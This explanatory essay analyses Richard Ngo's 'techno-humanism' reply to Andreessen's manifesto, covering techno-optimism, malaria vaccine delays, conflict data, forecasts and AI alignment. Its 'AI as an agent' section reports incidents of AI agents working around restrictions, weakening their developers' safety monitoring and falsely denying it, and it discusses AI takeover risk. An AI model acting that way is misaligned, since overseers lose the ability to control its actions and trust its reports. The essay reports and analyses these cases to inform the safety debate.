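# Richard Ngo's "Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century"

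## The manifesto Ngo answers, and how much of it Ngo accepts

*Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* replies to Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Richard Ngo, a researcher in AI safety and governance, published the essay in October 2023 on a blog and on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many of the regulars worry about advanced AI. Ngo was then working for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which had hired Ngo as an in-house futurist after a research engineering job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a year of a philosophy PhD at Cambridge, according to an interview Ngo gave to the podcast Manifold. Ngo resigned in November 2024 and has worked independently since. According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, Ngo told colleagues that the previous year's events had made it harder to trust that work there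 would do good in the long term. In the essay, Ngo says Andreessen's outlook was right for almost all of human history, but that advanced AI makes it a poor guide to this century. Ngo's replacement, "techno-humanism", keeps the enthusiasm for technology and liberty but uses science to understand what people value, so that progress serves those values.

### Weak and strong techno-optimism

Ngo and Andreessen both use "techno-optimism" to mean the view that technology, usually combined with free markets and liberty, reliably makes human life better. John Danaher's definition in *Techno-Optimism* leaves out markets. He says techno-optimists believe that good outweighs bad in the world, or eventually will, and that technology is a large part of the reason. Under this definition, believing that technology improves things isn't enough to make someone a techno-optimist, because things could improve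 and still be bad overall.

Danaher then sorts techno-optimists by how far they think the good outweighs the bad, how sure they are of it, and how much they credit technology. A strong techno-optimist thinks the good is certain to outweigh the bad by a wide margin, and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. A weak one thinks the good could outweigh the bad by a small margin, with technology important but not decisive. Danaher concludes that the strong forms are indefensible. A modest form might be defensible if it rests on human choices, and Danaher thinks any credible version also needs institutions good enough to select the right technologies.

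Danaher also distinguishes optimism about the present from optimism about the future. Someone can think the world is in wonderful shape but about to get much worse. Ngo's view is close to that, though he is more hopeful about AI.

### What Andreessen argues

Andreessen is a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, published the manifesto on 16 October 2023. He argues that everything good comes from growth, and that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich countries are losing population and natural resources run out, so he concludes that technology is the only lasting source of growth and is therefore necessary for everything good. He also comes close to calling it sufficient, since he thinks more technology can solve any material problem.

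On Danaher's scale, that is about as strong as a claim for technology can be. Andreessen is more guarded about how certain the outcome is. He says he is not a utopian, and he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that the future is open and people are responsible for it. In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) did not accept this disclaimer. It does seem inconsistent with Andreessen's call to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity" and his hope for a population of 50 billion or more.

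Andreessen also argues for markets. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says that knowledge of what people want and what things cost is scattered among buyers and sellers, and that prices convey this knowledge but no central planner could collect it. He adds that markets don't depend on good intentions, because a trade happens only if it benefits both sides. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates, and infers that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. He expects technology to keep pushing wages up, and says 300 years of history prove it.

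Andreessen describes AI as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and much else. He therefore argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls the deaths that AI would have prevented without the delay "a form of murder". He does not estimate how many deaths AI might cause.

Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen lists its enemies, which he says are ideas and not bad people. They include stagnation, central planning, regulatory capture, monopoly and a six-decade "demoralization campaign" conducted under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also wants to throw out the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. Ngo had been working on AI safety since 2018, and his reply is friendly even though Andreessen had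 just put "existential risk" first among the campaign's names and so counted Ngo's line of work among the enemies.

### How much Andreessen owes to Nick Land

Ngo's sharpest criticism of the manifesto concerns the thinkers it draws on. Accelerationism is the view that technological and economic change should go faster. Nick Land, an English philosopher who became known at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, holds an extreme version of it. Land argues that technology and capital reinforce each other. Profits pay for better machines, which bring more profit, and competition removes whoever holds back. In his view, this process favours its own growth, people matter only as long as that growth depends on them, and they will probably lose control of it.

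Ngo quotes two of Land's lines, "Nothing human makes it out of the near future" and "The planet has been run by imbeciles for long enough." Ngo calls Land anti-humanist because of the second, which suggests that Land is pleased rather than horrified by the forecast in the first. Ngo reads this as contempt for the things that make people who they are. For a longer version of this case, Ngo sends readers to "Meditations on Moloch", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that destroys what the competitors value.

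The manifesto contains some evidence for Ngo's claim that Andreessen's techno-optimism draws "heavily" on this. Andreessen credits Land by name with the phrase "techno-capital machine", uses it as the heading of one part and returns to it in two others. He includes Land among the 56 names and handles in a closing list of "Patron Saints", and says outright that he believes in accelerationism. The first two handles on the list belong to promoters of effective accelerationism, an online movement that took up some of Land's vocabulary, so some of Land's influence may have reached Andreessen through that movement.

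The manifesto mentions Land twice, but none of its arguments depend on him. Andreessen defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", whereas the process Land describes needs no deliberate push. Andreessen ties the term to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's idea that technical advances speed up later ones. He also explicitly rejects Land's conclusion, writing that the techno-capital machine is "not anti-human", that it "works for us", and that humans will always be the masters of technology. He takes his economics from Hayek, Adam Smith, David Ricardo and Milton Friedman.

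A LessWrong commenter on Ngo's essay found the mention of Land troubling for Ngo's reasons, but wondered whether Andreessen was only using Land to explain the economics, without endorsing a future without humans. The manifesto supports the commenter's reading. Even that reading may overstate Land's role, since Andreessen takes little more from him than a label and the image of a self-reinforcing loop.

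Still, part of Ngo's worry remains. Andreessen concedes it is "undoubtedly true" that machines remove some choice from people's lives by making decisions for them, but he answers that material abundance gives back more freedom than it takes. He gives no reason to think the machine will go on working for us. The closest he comes is his point that both sides of a trade must gain, which protects people as long as they are the ones trading. Land's forecast is about what happens once they no longer are, and Andreessen borrows the name of the machine without taking up the forecast. Ngo's more general complaint, that going faster leaves less time to notice a wrong turn, does not depend on Land's forecast.

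### What Ngo accepts

Ngo begins by conceding a lot to techno-optimism. For almost all of human history, Ngo writes, it was "fundamentally correct" as a view of how people should try to improve the world. Technology and markets produced health and wealth that people in earlier centuries could not have imagined, despite steady opposition. Ngo thinks most critics argue badly, and that even the best of them don't appreciate how much billions of people have gained. Ngo also thinks people still underrate what technology could do about climate change, tropical disease and extreme poverty, and expresses wistfulness at being unable to support techno-optimism without reservations.

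Ngo also accepts that obstruction kills people, and says that political and bureaucratic resistance has repeatedly stalled COVID and malaria vaccines, as well as gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, here to wipe out mosquitoes), causing millions of deaths. Ngo's example is RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended for wide use. Ngo writes that it spent twenty-three years "bogged down in clinical trials", and that WHO "precautions" accounted for six of those years even though other regulators had already approved the vaccine.

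Ngo's six-year interval is correct. The European Union's medicines regulator adopted a positive opinion on RTS,S in July 2015 (EMA, 2015), and WHO recommended it in October 2021. The twenty-three-year figure depends on the starting date. Counting from the first successful human trial in 1996 gives 25 years to the recommendation, so Ngo's figure is if anything a little low.

Ngo's description of those years is less precise than the numbers. "Approved" is too strong a word for EMA's step. EMA issued a scientific opinion, which WHO required before it would make a recommendation, while national regulators in the countries that would use the vaccine were responsible for licensing it. EMA expected to hear from WHO by November 2015, but WHO wanted pilot studies first. *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner*, an online discussion of the vaccine's history, gives some of WHO's reasons. Later analyses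 of the trial data had found more meningitis among older vaccinated children and more deaths among vaccinated girls. WHO did not believe the vaccine was responsible for these cases, but argued for more pilot studies to rule it out.

The pilots began in 2019. By the time of the recommendation, they had reached more than 800,000 children in three African countries, according to Severe Malaria Observatory's *Scientists share data from first WHO-recommended malaria vaccine*. Many children were therefore getting the vaccine during the last two of Ngo's six years. The four years before that are the best evidence for Ngo's complaint. They are harder to excuse because WHO itself doubted that the side effects it wanted to check were real.

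The rest of the delay looks less like obstruction. Gavi's *It Took 35 years to Get a Malaria Vaccine. Why?* attributes it to the parasite's complicated biology and a lack of urgency and funding. Works in Progress' *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023) recommends advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a vaccine if someone develops it. These commitments address a shortage of paying customers, which fits poorly with the story that markets were ready to supply a vaccine and officials obstructed them.

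RTS,S is also a fairly weak vaccine. In a large late-stage trial, protection among children aged 5 to 17 months started at 74% and fell to 28% after a year. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people each year, so the delay still led to deaths, but the "millions" must come mostly from the other technologies Ngo has in mind.

Ngo's other core tenet of techno-optimism is individual liberty, and Ngo's view of it is nearly the same as Andreessen's. Ngo credits free markets with near-miraculous prosperity, calls free speech the strongest enemy of tyranny, and also cites open-source projects, in which anyone may use and improve the shared work. Ngo gives two arguments for liberty. The first, from Hayek, is that even an ideally benevolent government could not compete with billions of people using the tools they have to improve their own lives, because they find solutions that no planner would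 have thought of. The second is that people who want more central control promise benefits soon but overlook how dependably somebody later captures or subverts the controls, sometimes with horrific results. Ngo thinks preventing this takes a "near-pathological focus on freedom", which is stronger language than most critics of Andreessen would use.

By 2026 Ngo was describing modern self-identified liberalism as "pretty hollowed out", saying that it kept the trappings of the older doctrine but tended to give in to what Ngo calls the woke left on most specific issues. Ngo's examples of positions that liberals could have defended were meritocracy, freedom of association, property rights and cultural compatibility as a criterion for immigration.

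### The analogy with early economics

In the essay's first paragraph, Ngo uses the history of economics to explain how he can accept this much of the manifesto and still reject its conclusion. Early economists studied economies without limited liability corporations, trade unions, depressions, labor markets or capital markets. Their theories were often right at the time, but many became wrong, sometimes disastrously, because economies changed.

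Ngo names no economist, but Thomas Malthus would fit. In 1798 Malthus argued that population growth would keep pulling ordinary people back toward subsistence. This described the preceding several thousand years quite well. It stopped being true of the industrializing countries at about the time he published it, and he could not have learned that from the historical record he was relying on.

Andreessen treats 300 years of rising wages as proof of what technology will do next. The analogy lets Ngo accept that whole record as evidence about the conditions that produced it, and ask whether those conditions still hold. But an analogy cannot show that they have changed, and techno-optimists have done well by ignoring the many people who announced that this time is different. Ngo seems aware of this, and writes that familiarity with the past is the best justification for optimism about the future.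 The case for a break with the past therefore needs other support, and Ngo rests nearly all of it on AI, writing that techno-optimism would still be the view to hold if the older dangers of technology were the main problem.

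## Why Ngo thinks AI undermines techno-optimism

Before turning to AI, Ngo describes three older "cracks" in techno-optimism. Over the last century technology has made wars bigger, allowed exploitation on a larger scale, and left civilization more exposed to reckless or malicious people. Ngo gives techno-optimists a partial answer to each, but some of the answers are weaker than Ngo makes them sound.

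### Larger wars

Machine guns and rapid-firing artillery made the First World War long and bloody. In the Second, air forces burned whole cities and the United States dropped two atomic bombs. Ngo thinks the Cold War was even more dangerous, and that only luck and a few brave people prevented a nuclear war. The essay names two Soviet officers, Vasily Arkhipov, who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo from a submarine during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Stanislav Petrov, who judged in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Ngo expects that someone will eventually build another weapon that could threaten the whole planet, and wants much sturdier mechanisms to stop anyone from deploying it.

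A LessWrong commenter asked what Ngo means by "deployed". Not deploying atomic weapons could mean that physicists know how to make a bomb but nobody makes one, or that countries have bombs but never use them. The essay doesn't settle this. Arkhipov and Petrov both dealt with weapons that already existed, which suggests that Ngo mainly means use. That standard would be too lax for an engineered virus, because a laboratory accident can release it without anyone deciding to use it.

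According to Ngo, techno-optimists answer that growing wealth has made the world far more peaceful, so wars are "far rarer now" even if they can be far bigger. Recent data do not support this. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports that conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's records begin in 1946. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counted a record 65 active conflicts in 35 countries in 2025, most of them within countries rather than between them, and more than 255,000 deaths. WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* gives a slightly lower total of about 244,600 deaths, the highest since 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide.

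The answer works better as a claim about the scale of conflict. The deaths in 2025 come to roughly 3 per 100,000 people worldwide, and the Second World War killed more than a hundred times that share in an average year. But Ngo attributes the absence of another world war to luck, so techno-optimists need a reason to think it wasn't. Wealth doesn't explain the recent trend, since the world got richer between 2023 and 2025 while conflicts between states quadrupled.

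### Larger exploitation

Ngo's historical examples of exploitation are the Atlantic slave trade and the mass deaths of civilians under communist and fascist regimes. Readers may think they are too enlightened to repeat those, so Ngo focuses on factory farming. It began less than a century ago, once better logistics and disease control made it possible to keep huge numbers of animals together. Ngo writes that factory farms kill a number of animals each year "comparable to the number of humans who have ever lived".

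That is about right. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that more than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat each year, and the Sentience Institute, which studies farming from an animal advocate's point of view, estimates that about three quarters of farmed land animals live on factory farms. That makes about 60 billion factory-farmed land animals a year, roughly half the number of humans who have ever lived. Including farmed fish, for which estimates start at nearly 80 billion a year, brings the yearly total above 117 billion.

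Ngo presents this crack as a problem of centralized power. That fits the totalitarian regimes, but private merchants and planters did much of the business of slavery, and competing companies run factory farms for willing customers. This makes the examples more awkward for techno-optimists than Ngo suggests. Andreessen defends markets on the ground that both sides of a trade must gain, but the victims here were the goods being traded, so the trade could go ahead without any gain to them.

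Techno-optimists expect technology to end factory farming too, through tastier substitutes and cheap meat grown from cells. It might, if people are allowed to buy these products. Florida and Alabama banned the sale of cell-grown meat in 2024, which Andreessen could fairly count as another case of obstruction. But even if the optimists are right, factory farming will have done harm on this scale for most of a century before another technology ends it.

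### Reckless and malicious use

Ngo grants that markets and technology have made the world sturdier in many ways, and is impressed that supply chains stayed largely intact at the height of COVID. Ngo's main example of technology making the world more fragile is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or more harmful in order to study it. Ngo writes that scientists with Chinese and American funding have "probably" already engineered one global pandemic, COVID.

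The evidence does not justify this much confidence. In a survey the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published in 2024, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts gave an average probability of 77% to a natural origin and 21% to a research accident. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, but with low confidence. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group found that most of the available evidence pointed to spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided information the group had requested. Even a leak would not show that COVID was engineered, because a laboratory can leak a virus collected in the wild. By 2023 almost all US intelligence agencies had concluded that the virus was not engineered.

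Ngo's argument doesn't depend on the claim, and works as long as laboratories can make a worse virus than COVID and one could get out, by accident or because somebody releases it. Ngo adds geoengineering, asteroid redirection and nanotechnology as other fields in which attack might overwhelm defense. The techno-optimist can reply that humanity "might yet stumble through" as it has so far, but this is the weakest of the techno-optimist's replies.

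### Why the cracks don't settle the matter

Ngo would still be a techno-optimist if these were the main problems. Ngo would worry about new weapons, and about the animals and other minds that people leave out of their moral concern, but would expect any remedy that undermined techno-optimism to do more harm than the problems themselves, because Ngo believes somebody always captures or subverts central controls. A reader who is less sure of that could abandon techno-optimism over the same three problems without considering AI.

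The journalist Matthew Yglesias makes a simpler objection in his newsletter Slow Boring. He recognizes that technological progress has been enormously good on the whole, but calls it the "Techno-Optimist's Fallacy" to conclude that every instance of it is good. One of his counterexamples is fentanyl, which manufacturers and dealers have learned to make and distribute much more efficiently over the past decade. Another is nuclear fission. Yglesias thinks activists did great damage in the 1970s by making nuclear power uneconomic to build, but he points out that this doesn't mean there should be no nuclear regulation, or that shops should sell warheads. He suspects that most techno-optimists would admit this if pressed, and that Andreessen is using a general enthusiasm for progress to avoid arguing about the particular risks of AI.

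It isn't clear that Andreessen commits the fallacy. He writes in the manifesto, in a line Yglesias quotes, that more technology can solve any material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology". So he accepts that a technology can cause harm, and relies on a later one to repair it. A reader of Slow Boring defended techno-optimists differently, writing that they don't think every technology is good, but don't trust activists and government officials to decide which ones to allow.

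Ngo has a good deal of sympathy with that reader, and his argument differs from Yglesias's. Someone could avoid the fallacy, agree that fentanyl is bad, and still expect technology as a whole to keep making life better. Ngo argues that AI undermines this expectation.

### The argument about AI agents

Ngo sets out the argument in a few paragraphs of prose. As a list of premises, it goes like this:

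1. Humans who are free to make their own decisions tend to push the world towards what humans value.
2. AI agents will come to make many of the decisions that humans make now.
3. AI agents will push the world towards what they themselves value.
4. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that their values match ours.

Ngo concludes that the good record of technology and liberty no longer supports confidence about the future, because that record depended on humans making the decisions. Ngo still thinks the most likely outcome is that AIs turn out wise and kind and act as teachers and mentors, and calls this exciting. But Ngo bases this hope on a guess about how AI will turn out, and 300 years of rising wages are not evidence for or against that guess.

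The cracks in techno-optimism already cast some doubt on the claim that free humans push the world towards human values. For example, free people ran the slave trade, and others took a long time to stop them. But Ngo says only that free humans "tend to" do this, and he attributes the claim to techno-optimists, who would find it hard to reject.

A techno-optimist is more likely to object that AI will follow human instructions, so its own values, if it has any, won't matter, just as employees do things at work that they wouldn't have chosen to do. Ngo answers that this objection gets weaker as tasks get longer and more complex. An AI that books a flight has few choices to make, but one that handles a company's hiring for a year has to decide repeatedly what counts as a good candidate and when to make an exception to a rule. Nobody can specify all of those decisions in advance, so the AI will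 make some of them according to its own dispositions.

Economists call the general difficulty the principal-agent problem. Suppose a car owner takes a noisy car to a mechanic, who says it needs a new gearbox. The owner (the principal) can't tell whether this is true, and the mechanic (the agent) earns more if the owner believes it. The owner's main protections are that another mechanic can give a second opinion and that a cheat may lose customers or end up in court. Ngo expects AI to weaken such protections, because AIs will do work that people can't check, communicate in ways people can't interpret, and coordinate with each other better than humans do. Hundreds of millions of people will also use copies of a single model, so a second opinion may come from another copy of the model that gave the first. When agents are far more capable than their principals, Ngo thinks the danger is closer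 to political instability than to overpaying for a gearbox, and careless principals "risk losing control entirely".

Ngo's argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody knows how to make AI values match ours, but he does little to defend it. He says the question is too large for the essay, refers readers to an open letter, a position paper and a curriculum, and reports a broad consensus that researchers don't understand how AI motivations develop or how they carry over to new situations.

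### AI as a tool

Ngo describes an earlier stage in which people use AI as a tool and it amplifies whatever they were already doing. Individuals become more capable and innovate faster, but wars, exploitation and reckless use also become more dangerous. Ngo says nobody knows which effect will be bigger. Predicting whether a technology will favor attackers or defenders (its offense-defense balance) would require foreseeing every use that later inventors will find for it. Hayek argued against central planning on much the same grounds, so techno-optimists who say that no planner can foresee a technology's benefits have little basis for claiming that they can foresee its harms.

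Software security provided a fairly clean test in October 2026. On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes came out, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but that no mass attack was known.

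Defenders did better than many had feared, and the tools that caused the alarm were the same ones that had found the flaws. The people who found the flaws also chose to report them, which defenders can't count on. If criminals had run the same audits first, there would have been no fixes to install. The case fits Ngo's view that the balance between offense and defense is hard to predict, though it is mild evidence against the view that offense was sure to win.

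### AI as an agent

Ngo expected people to stop thinking of AIs as tools "eventually", perhaps only once AI had far surpassed human intelligence. In practice the two stages have overlapped. In the month of the PHP fixes, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents had done things nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that its model Claude took on real websites during testing and internal work. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by the middle of the month. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two cases a few days later in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission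 to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it.

These reports show that capable agents sometimes act against their developers' wishes outside of artificial tests, but not that the agents have goals of their own. An agent that works around a barrier may be trying too hard to finish its assigned task, and OpenAI suggested that its two monitoring cases could be "benign" persistence. But an agent that wanted to escape oversight would also weaken its monitoring and deny doing it, so we can't tell from the behavior alone which explanation is right. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, which is good evidence for Ngo's claim that nobody understands AI motivations.

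It's also hard to say how common such behavior is. Nineteen cases mean little without the number of tasks that went as planned, and a company can only report what it catches. Most people who use these systems find them helpful and polite, but researchers disagree about how reassuring that is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes this question as an important point of dispute between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Both accept that current AIs seem "pretty nice", but they disagree about what this implies for later AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink humans.

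### How soon

The essay says that AI will "soon" match human intelligence and soon afterwards far surpass it. In 2026 Ngo was more specific, predicting that superintelligence would not arrive within the next eight years. Ngo recalled that around 2018 Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, the alignment researcher Jan Leike and a few others had predicted that AGI would probably exist by now. Ngo wrote that they were closer to the truth about the speed of progress than almost anyone, but that AGI hasn't arrived, even in the weak sense of an AI that could reliably replace a typical office worker. Ngo expects the same to happen to people who now forecast an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AIs building better AIs) within a few years, with things moving so fast that these people will seem to have been right.

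Ngo's reason is that AI has advanced much faster than expected on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but its abilities are far more uneven than the leaders of AI safety predicted. Ngo takes this as a sign that people are confused about what they are forecasting. Several commenters disagreed. One objected that a forecaster who gave AGI a 50% chance by a certain date has only lost a coin flip if the date passes without it. Another asked whether Amodei and Leike had said AGI was certain by now or only plausible, since the second claim would have held up very well.

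The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario "AI 2027", expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. Roughly, they mean AI good enough that a company would rather keep its AIs and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

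Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. When they kept only the model runs that matched it, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

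Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorses METR's findings but disputes the conclusions the AI Futures Project draws from them. Faster AI research is evidence that AI is automating AI research. Whether an AI that excels at this will soon excel at everything is a separate question, which METR's report doesn't address. People who expect a long wait usually think it won't, because progress in other fields depends on data that is slow to collect. This objection fits Ngo's point about uneven abilities and shows that the two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and Ngo could still be right about superintelligence. But Ngo can't accept the 35–65% chance of AI that beats experts at nearly everything before 2028.

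Other forecasters are spread over the whole range. Patel reports that Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI Futures update, sees a more than 50% chance that AIs will outdo any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, with a median of 2040 for full automation. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many people's changed views, including a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Recent experience supports the faster forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against the last 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had underestimated it. But Ngo's prediction is about a threshold that nobody has reached, and Ngo had already allowed for fast progress before that point.

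None of the premises depends on a date, so the argument still applies even if Ngo's slower forecast is right. The date mostly affects how long people have to learn how AI motivations work before they depend on those motivations. They might make real progress on that in eight years, but almost certainly not in one.

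## What techno-humanism means and the future it hopes for

If AI agents are going to make many of the decisions that people make now, people need to know much more about human values and about how minds and institutions work. Ngo's techno-humanism prioritizes studying these things scientifically, while keeping the techno-optimist's regard for technology and liberty. A techno-optimist can leave human values to the market because free people will pursue what they value whether or not anyone has studied it, but Ngo thinks this works only while humans make the decisions.

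### Harari's word and Ngo's use of it

Ngo borrowed the word "techno-humanism" from Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian whose bestseller *Homo Deus* appeared in English in 2016. Harari uses "humanism" for the belief that human feelings and choices are the highest source of authority, and thinks AI and biotechnology may make it obsolete. He predicts that two "techno-religions" will succeed it. One is data religion, whose followers believe that humans have finished their job and should hand over to new kinds of beings, according to passages that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *On Homo Deus* (2017). The other is techno-humanism, whose followers still put humans first but think humans must upgrade themselves to stay relevant. Harari told WIRED (2017) that this means "creating cyborgs and connecting humans to computers".

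Readers disagree about whether Harari recommends any of this. *Homo Deus as Utopian Myth* (Bentz, 2025) treats him as the prophet of a new myth. *Why Harari might not be the best political advisor you can pick* (Spiekermann, 2022) describes a study in which four coders classified 286 passages of *Homo Deus*. They judged that Harari shared the belief in human enhancement in 80% of his 40 claims about it, but that his tone was neutral in 75% of those claims. Harari argues in *Homo Deus* that techno-humanism is self-defeating, because techno-humanists treat the human will as the highest authority while developing ways to redesign it. Once an implant can change what somebody wants, "give people what they want" is no longer a useful instruction.

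Ngo broadly accepts Harari's description, but thinks re-engineering brains is a long way off. For the nearer term, Ngo proposes a different kind of upgrade, a deep understanding of our values and of how technology can help achieve them. This keeps Harari's aim that human values should still count once AI outdoes people, but pursues it through research instead of changes to the brain. It postpones Harari's problem without solving it. A good science of what people value would also be useful to anyone who wanted to change those values, such as advertisers.

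Ngo complains that people understand "machines but not minds" and "prices but not values", and blames this ignorance for the risks from bad political decisions, misaligned AI and a more fragile society. This is plausible for misaligned AI but much less so for factory farming, since most people who buy cheap chicken could find out in ten minutes how the bird lived, and many already know. Ngo could reply that knowing how to get people to act on their own beliefs is also a kind of understanding. But then almost any political failure would count as a lack of understanding, and blaming ignorance would explain little.

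### Why not effective altruism or transhumanism?

Ngo says this outlook is already common in effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. But he wants people to share a vision of the future, whereas effective altruists share beliefs about their obligations. That description of effective altruists seems fair, since two of them can give away the same share of their income, one to buy malaria nets and the other to fund AI safety, without agreeing on what the world should look like in 2100.

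Transhumanists, who think humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, have a vision of the future, but Ngo finds it so individualist that it neglects the relationships and communities most people value most. He cites two texts by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, including *Letter from Utopia* (2008), which he says "barely mentions the existence of other people".

Ngo is mostly right about the letter, though he exaggerates slightly. The narrator, a possible future self of the reader, writes on behalf of all his contemporaries. He also mentions love, a triumph with true friends and a conversation on a terrace, but as examples of the best moments in an ordinary human life. When he describes his own life in Utopia, he talks about his vast mind and his pleasure but mentions nobody he loves. He gives society one line, comparing it to a never-finished tapestry. The three transformations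 he recommends are a longer life, a stronger mind and greater well-being, and a person could undergo all of them alone.

The other text supports Ngo less well. Ngo complains that Bostrom's introduction to transhumanism leaves relationships to the last paragraph of the postscript, and *What Is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998) does, in a postscript dated 2001. But Bostrom writes there that love and friendship "cannot be left out of the equation", and that technology offers no easy fix for them. A machine might make you feel loved, he says, when you want a particular person to love you. He also warns against building a utopia that leaves out what people care about most, and asks for "technology for humanity". In the main text, he wants society to get better at working out what is true, and recommends betting markets on scientific questions, which Ngo also recommends. By 2001, Bostrom's transhumanism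 already included a good deal of techno-humanism, and the two differ more in emphasis than in principle.

Ngo rejects transhumanism, but the name he chose for his alternative makes the contrast even harder to see. A LessWrong reviewer, in *Book Review: Homo Deus*, says that "techno-humanism" is Harari's term for traditional transhumanism.

### The research programme

Ngo admits that "we don't understand our values" is a standard and usually unproductive criticism of techno-optimism. Critics tend to conclude that technologists should defer to academic humanities departments, which Ngo thinks produce far more ideology than understanding. He would rather use science and technology to understand our values, and gives some examples.

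Ngo hopes that studying artificial minds and their motivations will make AIs more trustworthy and also teach people about their own minds. Researchers have much better access to an AI than to a brain, because they can record everything that happens inside a model and run it again with one thing changed. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in a model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model brought the bridge into answers about almost anything. Finding a motive seems much harder. OpenAI, for example, failed to explain why its agents weakened their monitoring. It's also unclear how much this research would reveal about people. Models learn from human writing, so a model that seems envious may only be reproducing what people have written about envy.

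Ngo also wants the internet to be "full of experiments" in how people interact, whose results could improve existing institutions. Three that Ngo names already have a record:

- **Prediction markets** let people trade contracts that pay out if something happens, so that the price works as an estimate of its probability. In 1998 Bostrom complained that many countries banned betting on anything except sport and horses. Americans can now bet on elections and much else, but in 2025 most of the trading on Kalshi, one of the largest exchanges, was still on sport.
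- **Delegative democracy** lets people vote on each question themselves or lend their vote to somebody they trust. Kling and colleagues (2015) studied Germany's Pirate Party, which used such a system online. A few "super-voters" collected a lot of power, but they often voted with the majority and rarely used that power to change a result.
- **Adversarial collaboration** brings together researchers who disagree to run a joint study. Daniel Kahneman had found that happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth had found that it doesn't. With Barbara Mellers as referee, they concluded in 2023 that it levels off only for the unhappiest fifth or so of people.

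The third best supports Ngo's programme, because it settled a dispute about what makes people's lives go well. Markets and voting systems mostly help people predict or decide. A LessWrong commenter suggested polling people around the world in their own languages about their needs, moral intuitions and hopes, perhaps with an AI interviewer, which is closer to Ngo's stated aim. The commenter offered to pay $2–5 for a poll.

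Ngo proposes that politics draw on game theory, voting theory and bargaining theory, "starting with better voting systems". Suppose 35 of 100 voters prefer candidate A, 33 prefer B and 32 prefer C, and supporters of B and C all rank A last. If each person votes for one candidate, A wins, although 65 voters like A least. Under ranked-choice voting, officials drop C, who has the fewest votes, and pass those ballots to B, who wins by 65 to 35. But voters don't always want this improvement. In November 2024, Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon all voted against introducing it.

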